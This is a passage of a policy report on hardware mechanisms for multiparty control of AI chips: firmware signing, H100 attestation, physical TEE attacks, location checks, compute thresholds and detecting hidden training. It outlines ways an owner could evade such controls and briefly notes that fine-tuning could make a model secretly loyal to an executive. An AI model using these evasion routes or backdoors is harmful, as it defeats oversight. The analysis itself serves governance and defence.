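Petrie and colleagues reported in August 2024 that a proof of concept for flexHEG was under way. It used off-the-shelf components costing less than $5,000 a unit and was not meant to satisfy all the security requirements. By April 2025 there was a prototype that measured a chip's power use in detail. Power use can help reveal what kind of work a chip is doing, but measuring it falls far short of making the chip wait for three signatures. Consistent with this, Ansari's 2026 survey found no prototype of multiparty control over training runs.

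### Who signs changes to the rules

Suppose a chipmaker adopts the firmware design and its chips require licences from three of the five keyholders. Each chip has to store the keyholders' public keys, which are part of the firmware in Petrie's design. The manufacturer signs the firmware, which stops the chip's owner from changing the keys. But the manufacturer can write and sign a new version that contains only its own public key, or no licence check at all. The chip will accept this version because the signature is genuine and the version number is higher than the last.

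None of the three hardware features prevents this. Firmware verification gives the manufacturer its power, and rollback protection makes matters worse, because once the minimum version number has gone up, nobody can reinstall the version the keyholders approved. The chip therefore obeys either three of the five keyholders or the manufacturer alone. A thief who stole the manufacturer's signing key would have the same power, as would a government that could give the manufacturer orders. Petrie says chipmakers should probably not decide on licences, since they have a conflict of interest, but his design lets them overrule whoever does.

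To close this gap, the chip would have to check the keyholders' signatures before running any code that the manufacturer could replace. A firmware update probably can't achieve that on existing chips, because they would still check the manufacturer's key first. So the design that could be ready soonest supports joint control only while the manufacturer cooperates.

With embedded blocks, the manufacturer has no such power over chips it has already sold, because the public keys and the check are part of the circuit and no update can change them. The manufacturer could still build a secret bypass into the next batch, so Petrie proposes that auditors take apart a random sample of chips and photograph the circuits. A fixed circuit also means that nobody can correct a mistake or change the rule from three of five to four of seven. Threshold signatures would reduce this problem, because the holders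 of a joint key can replace members and change the number of shares needed to sign without changing the chip.

flexHEG is the only one of the three that treats rule changes as a joint decision from the start. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, the guarantee processor calculates a fingerprint of the proposed firmware and goes through the signatures that came with it. It ignores signers who are not on its list. It also ignores any signer it has already counted, since otherwise one keyholder could sign three times. It checks the remaining signatures against the stored public keys and accepts the update once the number of valid ones reaches the required level.

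An update can change the list of signers or the number required, so the threshold for updates matters more than the threshold for licences. If licences needed three signatures out of five but updates needed only two, two keyholders could install a rule that let them license everything by themselves. The number of parties who must agree before the chips can run is the smaller of the two thresholds.

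Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a large majority to replace the whole system and a smaller one to adjust a setting within fixed limits. That seems sensible as long as the number of signatures on a licence isn't one of those settings. But if updates need approval from four of the five keyholders, any two can block the repair of a security flaw.

Owners also have to install the updates, and a firm that dislikes a new rule could keep running the old firmware. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that each licence specify a minimum firmware version and that the guarantee processor stop the chip if its firmware is older. The firm could still ignore a new rule until its current licence ran out.

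Joint signing of updates solves the problem only for the firmware it covers. If the guarantee processor is on a network card and the card's maker can still sign the card's firmware without the other keyholders, the maker regains control. The factory that builds the guarantee processor poses a similar risk. Petrie and Aarne mention the option of fitting three processors from different manufacturers and following whichever two agree. This would extend joint control to manufacturing, although one faulty or malicious processor might then be able to disrupt the chip. Someone could also divert AI chips before the guarantee processors are attached. Petrie and colleagues note that these chips would be unrestricted unless each was designed to work only with its own guarantee processor.

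The flexibility is deliberate. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that decision-makers be able to change the rules "without retooling the hardware". In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie expect the technology to be most distinctive in international governance. Agreements between states may have to change several times during a chip's life.

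The AI safety researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple (2025) listed requirements for an acceptable update system in *flexHEG*, a talk given that February. One is that new rules can reach the chips as often as every ten minutes, so that the system could respond to an AI emergency. That would mean 144 updates a day, and a chip that recorded each one with a fuse might run out of fuses within a day. Chips would need a protected clock and rewritable secure memory, both of which are in the flexHEG plans. An isolated data centre could receive the updates through a one-way link that lets data in but not out.

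Dalrymple also wants limits on what the signers can do. They should have to disclose any rule that stops a chip from working, though they could keep some test data confidential. No update, whoever signed it, should let an authority secretly read the owner's data. Signers should also be able to give up powers permanently, by approving an update that rules out certain kinds of later update. Petrie and Aarne point out that this requires a part of the logic that nobody can modify. If that part had a flaw, nobody could repair it without the users' help.

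Finally, Dalrymple says that there should be "a quorum to change the quorum". One government could then introduce the system alone and later share control with others without new chips. This is probably the most realistic way for joint control to begin, but it depends on the first government giving up its monopoly. The governments that joined later would also need attestations that every chip had installed the change, because the first government would still have sole control of any chips running the old rule.

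## How far today's AI chips could support joint control

Nvidia's current data-centre chips can prove to a remote party that they are genuine and show which firmware they are running. They also reject firmware without a valid signature. The five keyholders in the running example would need both the remote proof and the signature check to control 100,000 H100s, but on today's chips both depend on Nvidia alone.

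### What an H100 contains

Nvidia publishes little detail about these features. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how they work on the H100 from patents, open-source drivers and the traffic between the chip and its software.

Every H100 has a device identity key, a secret number that Nvidia burns into fuses during manufacturing. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only one security processor inside the chip can access it. The key lets customers check that a chip is genuine. Keyholders could also use it to tie each operating licence to one chip.

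Secure boot starts the chip in stages, and each stage checks the signature on the next stage's firmware before running it. Nvidia built this to keep out malicious firmware. The H100 has this firmware verification, which is one of the three hardware features that Petrie's licence check needs. Some boards carry a separate controller from another company, Microchip, which checks the earliest firmware a second time but doesn't require a second party to sign it.

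To produce an attestation, the chip combines its identity secret with fingerprints of its firmware to create a signing key, then signs a report on its own state. The customer can run a program called a verifier, which compares the report with a list of approved values to check whether anyone has altered the chip. But the report covers only firmware and settings, so keyholders couldn't tell from it whether the chip was working on a medical model or on something they had refused to approve.

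Confidential computing is Nvidia's name for running the AI chip as part of a trusted execution environment, which hides code and data from the machine's operator. It encrypts what passes between the chip and the server's central processor and stops the operator from reading the chip's protected memory. Nvidia built it for customers who rent chips in the cloud and don't want the cloud company to see their data.

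The H100 has something close to a start permission. After a successful attestation, the user can switch the chip into a "ready" state for confidential work. But the user decides whether to do this, and the chip also works with confidential computing turned off. Confidential computing is meant to stop the operator from reading a cloud customer's data, but keyholders worry that the operator will use the chip at all, which it does nothing to prevent.

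Ansari describes another possible starting point, the H100's counters, which record arithmetic operations, memory use and traffic between chips. New logic could make the chip stop when a counter reached the limit in the chip's licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter a chip but the weakest against a hostile owner, because the counters are debugging tools that firmware can access.

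### Where the chain of trust ends

To check an H100's identity, a verifier follows a chain of five certificates, each used to verify the one below it. The chain starts with a root certificate that Nvidia signed itself. The verifier uses its own stored copy of the root, so a corrupted driver can't supply a false one. It also uses one Nvidia service to check whether any certificate in the chain is no longer valid, and another to get the list of approved firmware measurements. Nvidia therefore decides which chips count as genuine and which firmware counts as safe.

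Nvidia's confidential computing works only with a central processor that has its own trusted execution environment, usually one from Intel or AMD. A customer who wants to check the whole machine therefore depends on two manufacturers rather than on Nvidia alone. This is still not joint control, because each company vouches only for its own part and neither has to approve the work. It also makes the system easier to break, because an attacker who gets into the protected area on the central processor also undermines the protection of the AI chip, as Gu and colleagues point out.

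Today, each of the five keyholders could run its own verifier and refuse to sign a licence until the check passed, so none would have to trust another's result. But all five verifiers would still rely on Nvidia's root certificate. If Nvidia, or someone who had stolen its root key, certified software that imitated a chip, all five would accept it.

Rival governments would also find the H100 hard to inspect. Gu and colleagues read the whole region of addresses that a server uses to control the chip. With confidential computing on, nearly all of the roughly four million readings came back as zero, but 1,042 returned nonzero values, and no public document explains what they all do. The researchers asked Nvidia why these remain accessible. They also found unencrypted information in a command channel, which could let the operator repeat or omit some commands. They reported these problems to Nvidia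 before publication, and neither provides a way to take over the chip. But a government relying on the chip to enforce a treaty would want to know much more about it than outsiders can currently find out.

### Newer Nvidia chips, AMD and Google

On the machine that Gu and colleagues tested, confidential computing worked with only one H100 at a time, but a frontier training run needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Blackwell, the next generation, can encrypt the fast links between the chips in a server, and that each chip releases the keys for a confidential session only after attestation succeeds.

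Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends this to whole racks. Attesting dozens of AI chips, central processors and network switches as one system is difficult, according to the description of an Nvidia talk at the CC Summit (2026). If it works reliably, keyholders could license a rack instead of sending separate licences to its 72 chips, but this would not change who certifies the rack.

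AMD's server processors, which are CPUs rather than AI chips, have a similar arrangement to Nvidia's. Each has a chip endorsement key, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's trusted execution environment, refers to AMD's own specification for issuing the certificates. Much less is public about the security features of AMD's AI accelerators and Google's TPUs, and there seems to be no independent study of either comparable to the work on the H100. Google's chips raise an extra difficulty because Google both designs them and operates many of them. If it also signs their firmware, it could use its signing key to override the keyholders who wanted to restrain it.

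### What physical attacks have shown

In two papers for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading peer-reviewed conference, researchers broke the trusted execution environments of Intel and AMD processors by attaching hardware to the server. One of the attacks, Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, requires brief access to the server's motherboard and a device that costs less than 50 euros to build. The researchers say maintenance staff could carry it out without leaving a trace.

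The other attack, *TEE.fail*, works on newer servers. CyberInsider reports that its equipment costs less than $1,000, much of it second-hand, and that the attack can extract secret keys and subvert attestation. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on those servers' processors, so the researchers also broke the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, according to SecurityWeek.

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because physical attacks are outside what the technology is meant to prevent. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice named after the attack, though it says that a setting on its newer processors gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks largely to a shared weakness in the processors' memory encryption, which manufacturers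 can correct only in new hardware.

These results weaken the case for joint control through attestation more than the case for locks. Both attacks target the central processor and its memory. The AI chip has its own memory, sealed in the same package as the chip, and Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe it would probably destroy the chip. A licence check inside the AI chip might therefore survive both attacks, but if keyholders relied on the server's attestations to approve work, the firm could send them false ones.

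### Why an owner is harder to keep out

Intel advises anyone who relies on one of its processors to understand how well the machine is physically protected. *TEE Anchor* similarly says that machines in closely guarded data centres are safer from these attacks. It proposes that organizations vouch for the machines they control, in addition to the manufacturer's certificate. This is sensible for a bank that rents chips from a large cloud company, because the bank can reasonably expect the company to keep strangers out and avoid a scandal.

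It doesn't help if the company itself is the threat. In the running example, the firm employs the guards and the maintenance staff, so its promise that nobody has touched the servers gives the keyholders little assurance. The firm also has much more time than an intruder. It could take a server to a laboratory for six months, and if it ruined 1,000 chips while learning how to defeat a lock, it would lose only 1% of its stock.

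The equipment would be cheap too. At eight AI chips per server, as in the machine that Gu and colleagues used, the cluster has 12,500 servers. If the firm had to attach a 50-euro device to each one, the parts would cost 625,000 euros, far less than 1% of the price of the cluster. The labour would cost more, and someone involved might reveal the attack. But a lock meant to stop the owner has to resist attacks that a hobbyist couldn't afford.

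Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable as long as inspectors can detect a break-in, which is the standard nuclear inspectors apply. Hardware that can be attacked without leaving a trace fails even this weaker test. To detect such an attack, keyholders would need seals on the servers, cameras the firm doesn't control, or their own staff in the building.

### Finding out where chips are

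Governments have so far shown more interest in knowing where chips are than in locking them. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by buying chips in third countries and shipping them on.

The usual proposal for locating a chip relies on its identity key. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look more distant. However, an owner who extracted the key could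 have another machine answer in the chip's place.

Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The US Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed mandatory tracking in March 2026 and called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Infobae reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist and chip designer, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply, though they had never put it in writing.

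Nvidia itself then began to require tracking. It introduced its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a tool for data-centre operators. The customer installs a program that sends information about the chips' health, use and configuration to Nvidia's service. Nvidia says the program is open source and can't change anything on the machine. The service offers attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the Hopper generation, so it could collect temperature readings from the H100s in the running example but couldn't verify that their firmware was genuine.

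Participation was voluntary at first. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs pointed out that smugglers could decline to install the program. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialize in AI to use the service, so that the US Commerce Department could audit where their chips were. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as in the single cluster of the running example.

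It's too early to say how well the requirement will work. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations during an audit. Nvidia has not announced penalties either, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid also notes that a company can rent chips in another country without importing any, so a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it.

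### From tracking to licensing

The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for exported chips, though inspections or sworn statements could satisfy this requirement. It would also require chipmakers to report credible signs that chips had reached prohibited users. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to include the act in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

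Foster has also announced a bill for 2027 that goes beyond locating chips. Companies would need licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Reuters reported that, under a similar earlier plan, he wanted regulators to stop chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. It also reported that he believed much of the technology for tracking chips was already in Nvidia's products.

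Foster's planned bill comes closest to a start permission among current US political proposals. Its effect will depend on the text, which he has not yet introduced. For example, if a chip needs a licence only to connect to a network, a smuggler might be able to run it offline. The bill also appears to extend export controls, under which one government decides. But joint control would need mostly the same engineering, because going from one required signature to three is a small change.

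All these measures concentrate control instead of sharing it. Fleet Intelligence lets Nvidia monitor other companies' chips and lets the US government audit them. The Chip Security Act would make government monitoring compulsory, and a licensing law could also give the government control of the chips. Monitoring would be fairly easy to share, since a data centre could send its attestations to five bodies as readily as to one. Sharing control of the chips would require Nvidia to build chips that accept commands from another party, and the US government to allow it.

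### Backdoors and kill switches

In 2025, after members of Congress had proposed mandatory tracking, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips. TRT World reports that China's top cybersecurity regulator asked whether such features could give the United States backdoor access to secure systems. Nvidia said that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and argued against adding them. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", only vulnerabilities that need to be eliminated.

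Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this, since it could lose foreign customers who think Washington can turn off their chips. But no public evidence contradicts Nvidia's claim about its current products, and locating a chip by the delay in its replies doesn't require a kill switch. The regulator's worry is still understandable, because Nvidia signs the firmware and could add a kill switch to a future version. Customers who installed it would have no easy way to find out.

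A joint lock with a published design would not be a secret backdoor, and a Chinese keyholder could help decide when it opened. That answers part of the objection, but not Nvidia's point about vulnerabilities, because a flaw in the lock could let an attacker disable every chip that had it. Chinese officials would also have to believe that an American company's chips matched the published design.

### Chips already sold

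Nvidia introduced confidential computing with the Hopper generation, so older chips such as the A100 don't have it, and a software update can't add the circuits it needs. Even the H100s in the running example would need new firmware before they could check a licence, and the firm would have to install it. Part of an H100's firmware comes with the driver, which loads it each time the chip starts. A firm that didn't want the licence check could keep using its existing driver.

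Keyholders would have some influence over such a firm. Nvidia could refuse to repair chips that ran old firmware, or sell new chips only to customers who had updated their old ones. Governments could also register the old chips and inspect them, though this would only show where the chips were, not control their use. None of these measures would work well on smuggled chips, because their owners already manage without Nvidia's help.

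The alternative is to wait until old chips are too slow to matter. Petrie and Aarne's figures imply a wait of roughly four to eight years, and Ansari cites an estimate of five and a half to eight. Ansari warns that chipmaking may stay concentrated in a few companies for only about that long. If competitors elsewhere learn to make comparable chips without locks by then, persuading Nvidia to lock its chips will no longer be enough.

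The table sorts the components by stage of development. "In use" means commercial products or working networks rely on the component, "demonstrated" means a prototype has worked, and "designed only" means there is a design but no working prototype.

| Component | Maturity | What joint control would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | In use on the H100 and newer Nvidia chips | Proof of identity that doesn't rest on Nvidia's root key alone |
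| Secure boot and signed firmware | In use | Several required signers instead of one |
| Attestation | In use | Separate verifiers for the keyholders, and evidence about the workload |
| Confidential computing | In use, but optional | A mode that the owner can't turn off, and resistance to physical attacks |
| Operation counters | In use for debugging | Protection from the owner, and a limit that a licence sets |
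| Fleet Intelligence | In use on more than 100,000 chips, by Nvidia's count | Access for other parties, and a way to stop work |
| Threshold signatures | In use on Ethereum | AI chips that require them |
| Licences that unlock chip functions | In use on some Intel processors | An equivalent for AI chips, with several issuers |
| Location checks by signal delay | Demonstrated on the H100 | A lock, since location alone stops nothing |
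| Licence check in an AI chip's firmware | Designed only | A manufacturer willing to sign it, and owners willing to install it |
| Thousands of small locks across a chip | Designed only | A new generation of chips |
| Joint signing of firmware updates | Designed only | A chip that the manufacturer can't update alone |
| Self-destructing enclosure for an AI chip | Designed only | Cooling, a way to make repairs, and tests against a state's laboratories |

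## Which workloads should need joint permission

The joint-permission rule has to apply only to frontier-scale workloads. Otherwise, three of the five keyholders would have to approve every job on the 100,000-chip cluster. A large AI company runs tests, fixes faults and answers customers' questions around the clock, and no group of governments or auditors could judge each job.

Regulators usually use a threshold to decide which workloads to cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value on some measure gets more scrutiny. The measure could be the total number of operations, the number of linked chips, the speed of the links, the type of work or the capability of the resulting model.

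Keyholders can count chips and links before a run starts, but they can count operations only during the run, and they can't test a model until it exists. If permission to start depends on the number of operations, keyholders therefore have to rely on the developer's advance declaration, with a meter that stops the chips if the declaration is false.

### What 10²⁶ operations amount to

Most existing rules set thresholds by the number of operations (FLOP) used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶, as the revoked US executive order did. These laws require tests, reports or transparency, but not permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training above specified thresholds, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷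 FLOP.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they reach 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Each chip then does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29 days for the 100,000 chips in the running example. The same cluster would reach the strictest of the proposed limits in about seven hours and the loosest in nine and a half months.

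If the work is divided equally, each chip performs 10²¹ operations. Petrie measures his licences in clock cycles, and a chip runs about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ cycles in 29 days, the equivalent of a little more than four of his sample licences.

Suppose the keyholders let every chip do 10²¹ operations before it needed joint approval. The firm could then complete almost the whole run without asking anyone, and if it bought another 100,000 chips it could do twice as much. A hospital with 100 chips would also use up its allowance after 29 days, having done only 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold. If the allowance renewed every month, the hospital could carry on, but the firm could do more than 10²⁷ operations in a year.

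A better rule would divide 10²⁶ by the number of chips an owner has. Each of the hospital's chips could then run for 79 years. The firm's chips would still stop after 29 days, even if they had only been answering customers' questions. A budget for each chip is easy to enforce, but a good rule must also depend on which chips are working together and what they are doing.

### Metering a run

Clock cycles measure how long a chip has been on, but the number of operations per cycle varies. A firm that raised its utilization from 40% to 60% would get 50% more operations from the same budget of cycles. An H100 is also about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. To be safe, keyholders could assume that every chip always works at full speed, but honest users would then exhaust their budgets early. Petrie and Aarne suggest estimating a chip's operations from its performance counters, the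 code it executes, or its power use.

Adding up the counts for a whole cluster is harder. A developer could claim that 80% of its chips were doing inference when all of them were training one model, or present one long run as several unrelated ones. In the flexHEG design, the supervising processors would prevent this by counting every operation that could have influenced a result.

Each chip starts with its memory wiped and its count at zero. Whenever it sends data to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a log of how much work each contributing chip has done. The receiving processor merges this log with its own, keeping the higher number for any chip listed in both. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the message carried only a total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate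 entries for A and B, it gets the correct total of 3,000. A log of a million sources would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips exchange anyway.

The developer could still try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back in as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would require either that an auditor confirm where large amounts of incoming data came from or that the chips wait a long time before using it. They estimate that with a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ in stages would take at least 30 months. This scheme needs the interlock that controls all data entering the chip, so it exists only as a design.

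In an older proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), inspectors would check runs afterwards. Each chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of the training data, settings and intermediate versions of each model. Inspectors would then sample chips at random and repeat parts of the training to check that the declared run produced the snapshots.

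Inspectors may need to check only a small sample of chips. If the firm hid a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, the run would last 289 days, and inspectors who checked 30 random chips would have a 96% chance of picking at least one that had taken part. But the scheme is designed to catch a developer who wants to seem compliant, and it wouldn't stop one who no longer cared. Shavit also says it doesn't cover small training runs or the use of copied weights.

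Later researchers kept the idea of repeating part of the work, but had to work out where to do it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call for a data centre that all parties trust not to leak secrets, which they describe as "a tall order". Petrie and Aarne list snapshots as an option for flexHEG, but warn that manual audits could take skilled engineers a lot of time.

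### Counting chips and limiting their links

Counting linked chips is simpler, and inspectors can do it before a run begins. The revoked US executive order covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second with links faster than 100 gigabits a second. The rule later proposed to implement it kept the computing threshold but raised the link threshold to 300 gigabits a second. A rule based on computing speed has to specify the arithmetic, because the 100,000 H100s, at 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, would fall just short of 10²⁰ in 16-bit arithmetic but easily exceed it in 8-bit.

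Developers can also train one model at several sites that exchange relatively little data, as volunteer networks do. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) used a simulator to study training runs spread across many sites, each too small for regulators to register. He concludes that such runs could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training, though at a higher cost than in a single cluster. A threshold based only on cluster size could therefore miss them.

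The simulator extrapolates far beyond any published run of this kind, and Rahman calls its precise figures for the largest runs very uncertain. He recommends counting a site's memory as well as its speed, keeping a registry of chips, rewarding whistleblowers and inspecting suspected sites at short notice. He expects registries and whistleblower programmes to work much better against private developers than against states.

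If every chip needs a licence, moving chips to a smaller site doesn't unlock them. Developers could still avoid joint permission if the rule exempts small clusters or if they have older chips without locks. Keyholders could close the first loophole by applying the threshold to all of an owner's chips together, wherever they are.

Keyholders could limit the speed of the links between chips instead of counting the chips. Training chips constantly exchange large updates to the weights, whereas a chatbot sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The 100,000 chips would make about 780 such groups, and a group working alone would take 62 years to finish a 10²⁶ run. Joint permission would then be needed only to connect the groups. Inspectors would need physical access to check the limit,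 but wouldn't have to see any code.

Limiting bandwidth between sites looks like one of the more practical ideas, since Scher and Thiergart think it would take only minor changes to existing technology. However, newer training methods send much less data between sites, so a limit that was low enough in 2024 may be too high now. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* treats bandwidth as a secondary check because it is too complex and variable to be a clear trigger. Slow links would also not restrain inference.

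### Telling training from inference

If only training needs joint permission, somebody has to check that chips declared for inference aren't being used for training. Researchers published three sets of experiments on this in 2026.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and taught a program to recognize training, which it did with 98.2% accuracy. They then disguised training in 20 ways and tested the program on each disguise that it had not been shown. It caught 92.2% on average, but its accuracy on the hardest cases was between 43% and 87%.

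Even the program's ordinary error rate would cause many false alarms at scale. It mistook about 3% of other work for training, so if all 100,000 chips were doing inference, it would wrongly flag some 3,000. A frontier run uses thousands of chips for weeks, so keyholders could ignore isolated alarms and look for large groups of them. This would also make up for a low detection rate on single chips, unless a disguise that worked on one chip worked equally well on the rest.

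The readings also pass through software that the firm controls, so the firm could replay old readings while the chips did something else. Rahman and Tajdari assume that protected hardware prevents this. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by clamping a current sensor around the power cable of an H200, a close relative of the H100. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Training was recognizable mainly by a brief drop in power draw when the chip updates the weights.

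The four disguises tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. A detector not trained on a given disguise caught at least 99% of training under three of them, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The keyholders would have to own the sensor, and would probably need staff on site at all times to protect it.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of training or of attempts to disguise it. On one H200 running a small model, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, after a median of three seconds.

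The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about three false alarms a second. If the operator secretly trains while the verifier is making the detector's reference recording, the detector can also miss hidden training later without any sign that something is wrong. Kimpson suggests regularly testing the detector on work that the verifier knows to be training, but this didn't expose every kind of corruption.

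The results are encouraging, but two of the three studies used a single chip, and none tested a frontier-scale cluster. The methods also detect a run only after it has begun. Keyholders could use them to decide when to operate a stop switch or refuse the next licence, but permission to start a run would still begin with the firm's declaration.

### How quickly a threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, but estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3 to 60 times less compute each year. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly later developers match a capability that others have already reached. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds individual estimates between 2 and 400 times a year, with a median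 of about 10, but calls the method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also estimates that the compute needed falls several-fold each year, and warns against trusting the specific numbers.

The table shows how many H100s would be enough to repeat, in 29 days, a result that takes 100,000 today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
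|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 60 times | 1,700 | 28 | Fewer than 1 |

The last row shouldn't be taken literally. But even at the slowest of these rates, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years to cover the same capability. As the threshold fell, more ordinary users would need permission. *The Closing Window* predicts that small, unmonitored clusters would eventually be enough for dangerous models.

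However, some of these improvements may work only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in compute, not time, may explain most of the measured progress. If so, small clusters benefit less than the table implies, and a cap on the largest runs would itself slow the ageing.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. To keep a particular dangerous capability under joint control, keyholders have to lower the threshold as methods improve. To stop anyone from getting far ahead of everyone else, they need to restrain only the largest current runs. Those have grown about fourfold a year, so this threshold might rise. The argument about seizing power fits the second purpose better, because an AI workforce gives its owner less of an advantage if rivals have similar ones. The first purpose suits risks such as biological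 weapons, because a model that could help someone make one is dangerous however many people have it.

Testing a model's capabilities would avoid the guesswork, but the results come too late to decide whether training may start, and tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* therefore proposes using test results to adjust the threshold. When a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed, the permitted number of operations goes down.

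### Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and fleets of copies

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and the developer trains it on the ones that succeed. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which look like inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of one part training to four parts inference and projects that inference's share will grow. At that ratio, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations that counted only the training part would let a developer use 5 × 10²⁶ in total before reaching it. Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary.

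The flexHEG count would handle this case better, since it includes any type of work that influenced the final weights. Petrie and Aarne mention a possible exception for failed attempts that a chip never sends on. The exception looks small, because each chip keeps a running total, which would include the earlier failures when the chip sends on its next successful attempt.

Fine-tuning adapts a finished model with a little more training. One of the treaty proposals bans it above 10²³ operations, which the 100,000 chips could do in 42 minutes. If only the fine-tuning operations count, almost all fine-tuning falls below a threshold of 10²⁶. If the original training counts too, every small adaptation of a frontier model needs joint permission, even one that teaches it to use a hospital's forms. A separate, lower limit is a reasonable compromise, but it wouldn't catch every important case, because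 a chief executive might need only a small amount of fine-tuning to make a finished model secretly loyal to him.

Running many copies of a model requires no new training. The firm could take a model that the keyholders approved last year and run it on all 100,000 chips, which at the blogger's rate would match about 840,000 full-time workers. This may be the most important case for a power grab, and existing thresholds don't cover it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU, US and British regimes place no obligation on inference. Developers can also make up for less training with more inference, for example by having a model try a problem many times.

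Counting linked chips doesn't work here, because copies of a model can run separately. The keyholders would have to limit the total number of chips on which one owner runs highly capable models. They could use capability tests to decide which models count, since these models already exist. But a fixed allowance would permit more work every year. Suppose anyone could use 10,000 H100s for inference without permission, enough to match 84,000 workers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of a given performance about threefold a year. If the number of workers matched per chip grew at the same rate, the allowance would match about 250,000 workers after one year and 750,000 after two.

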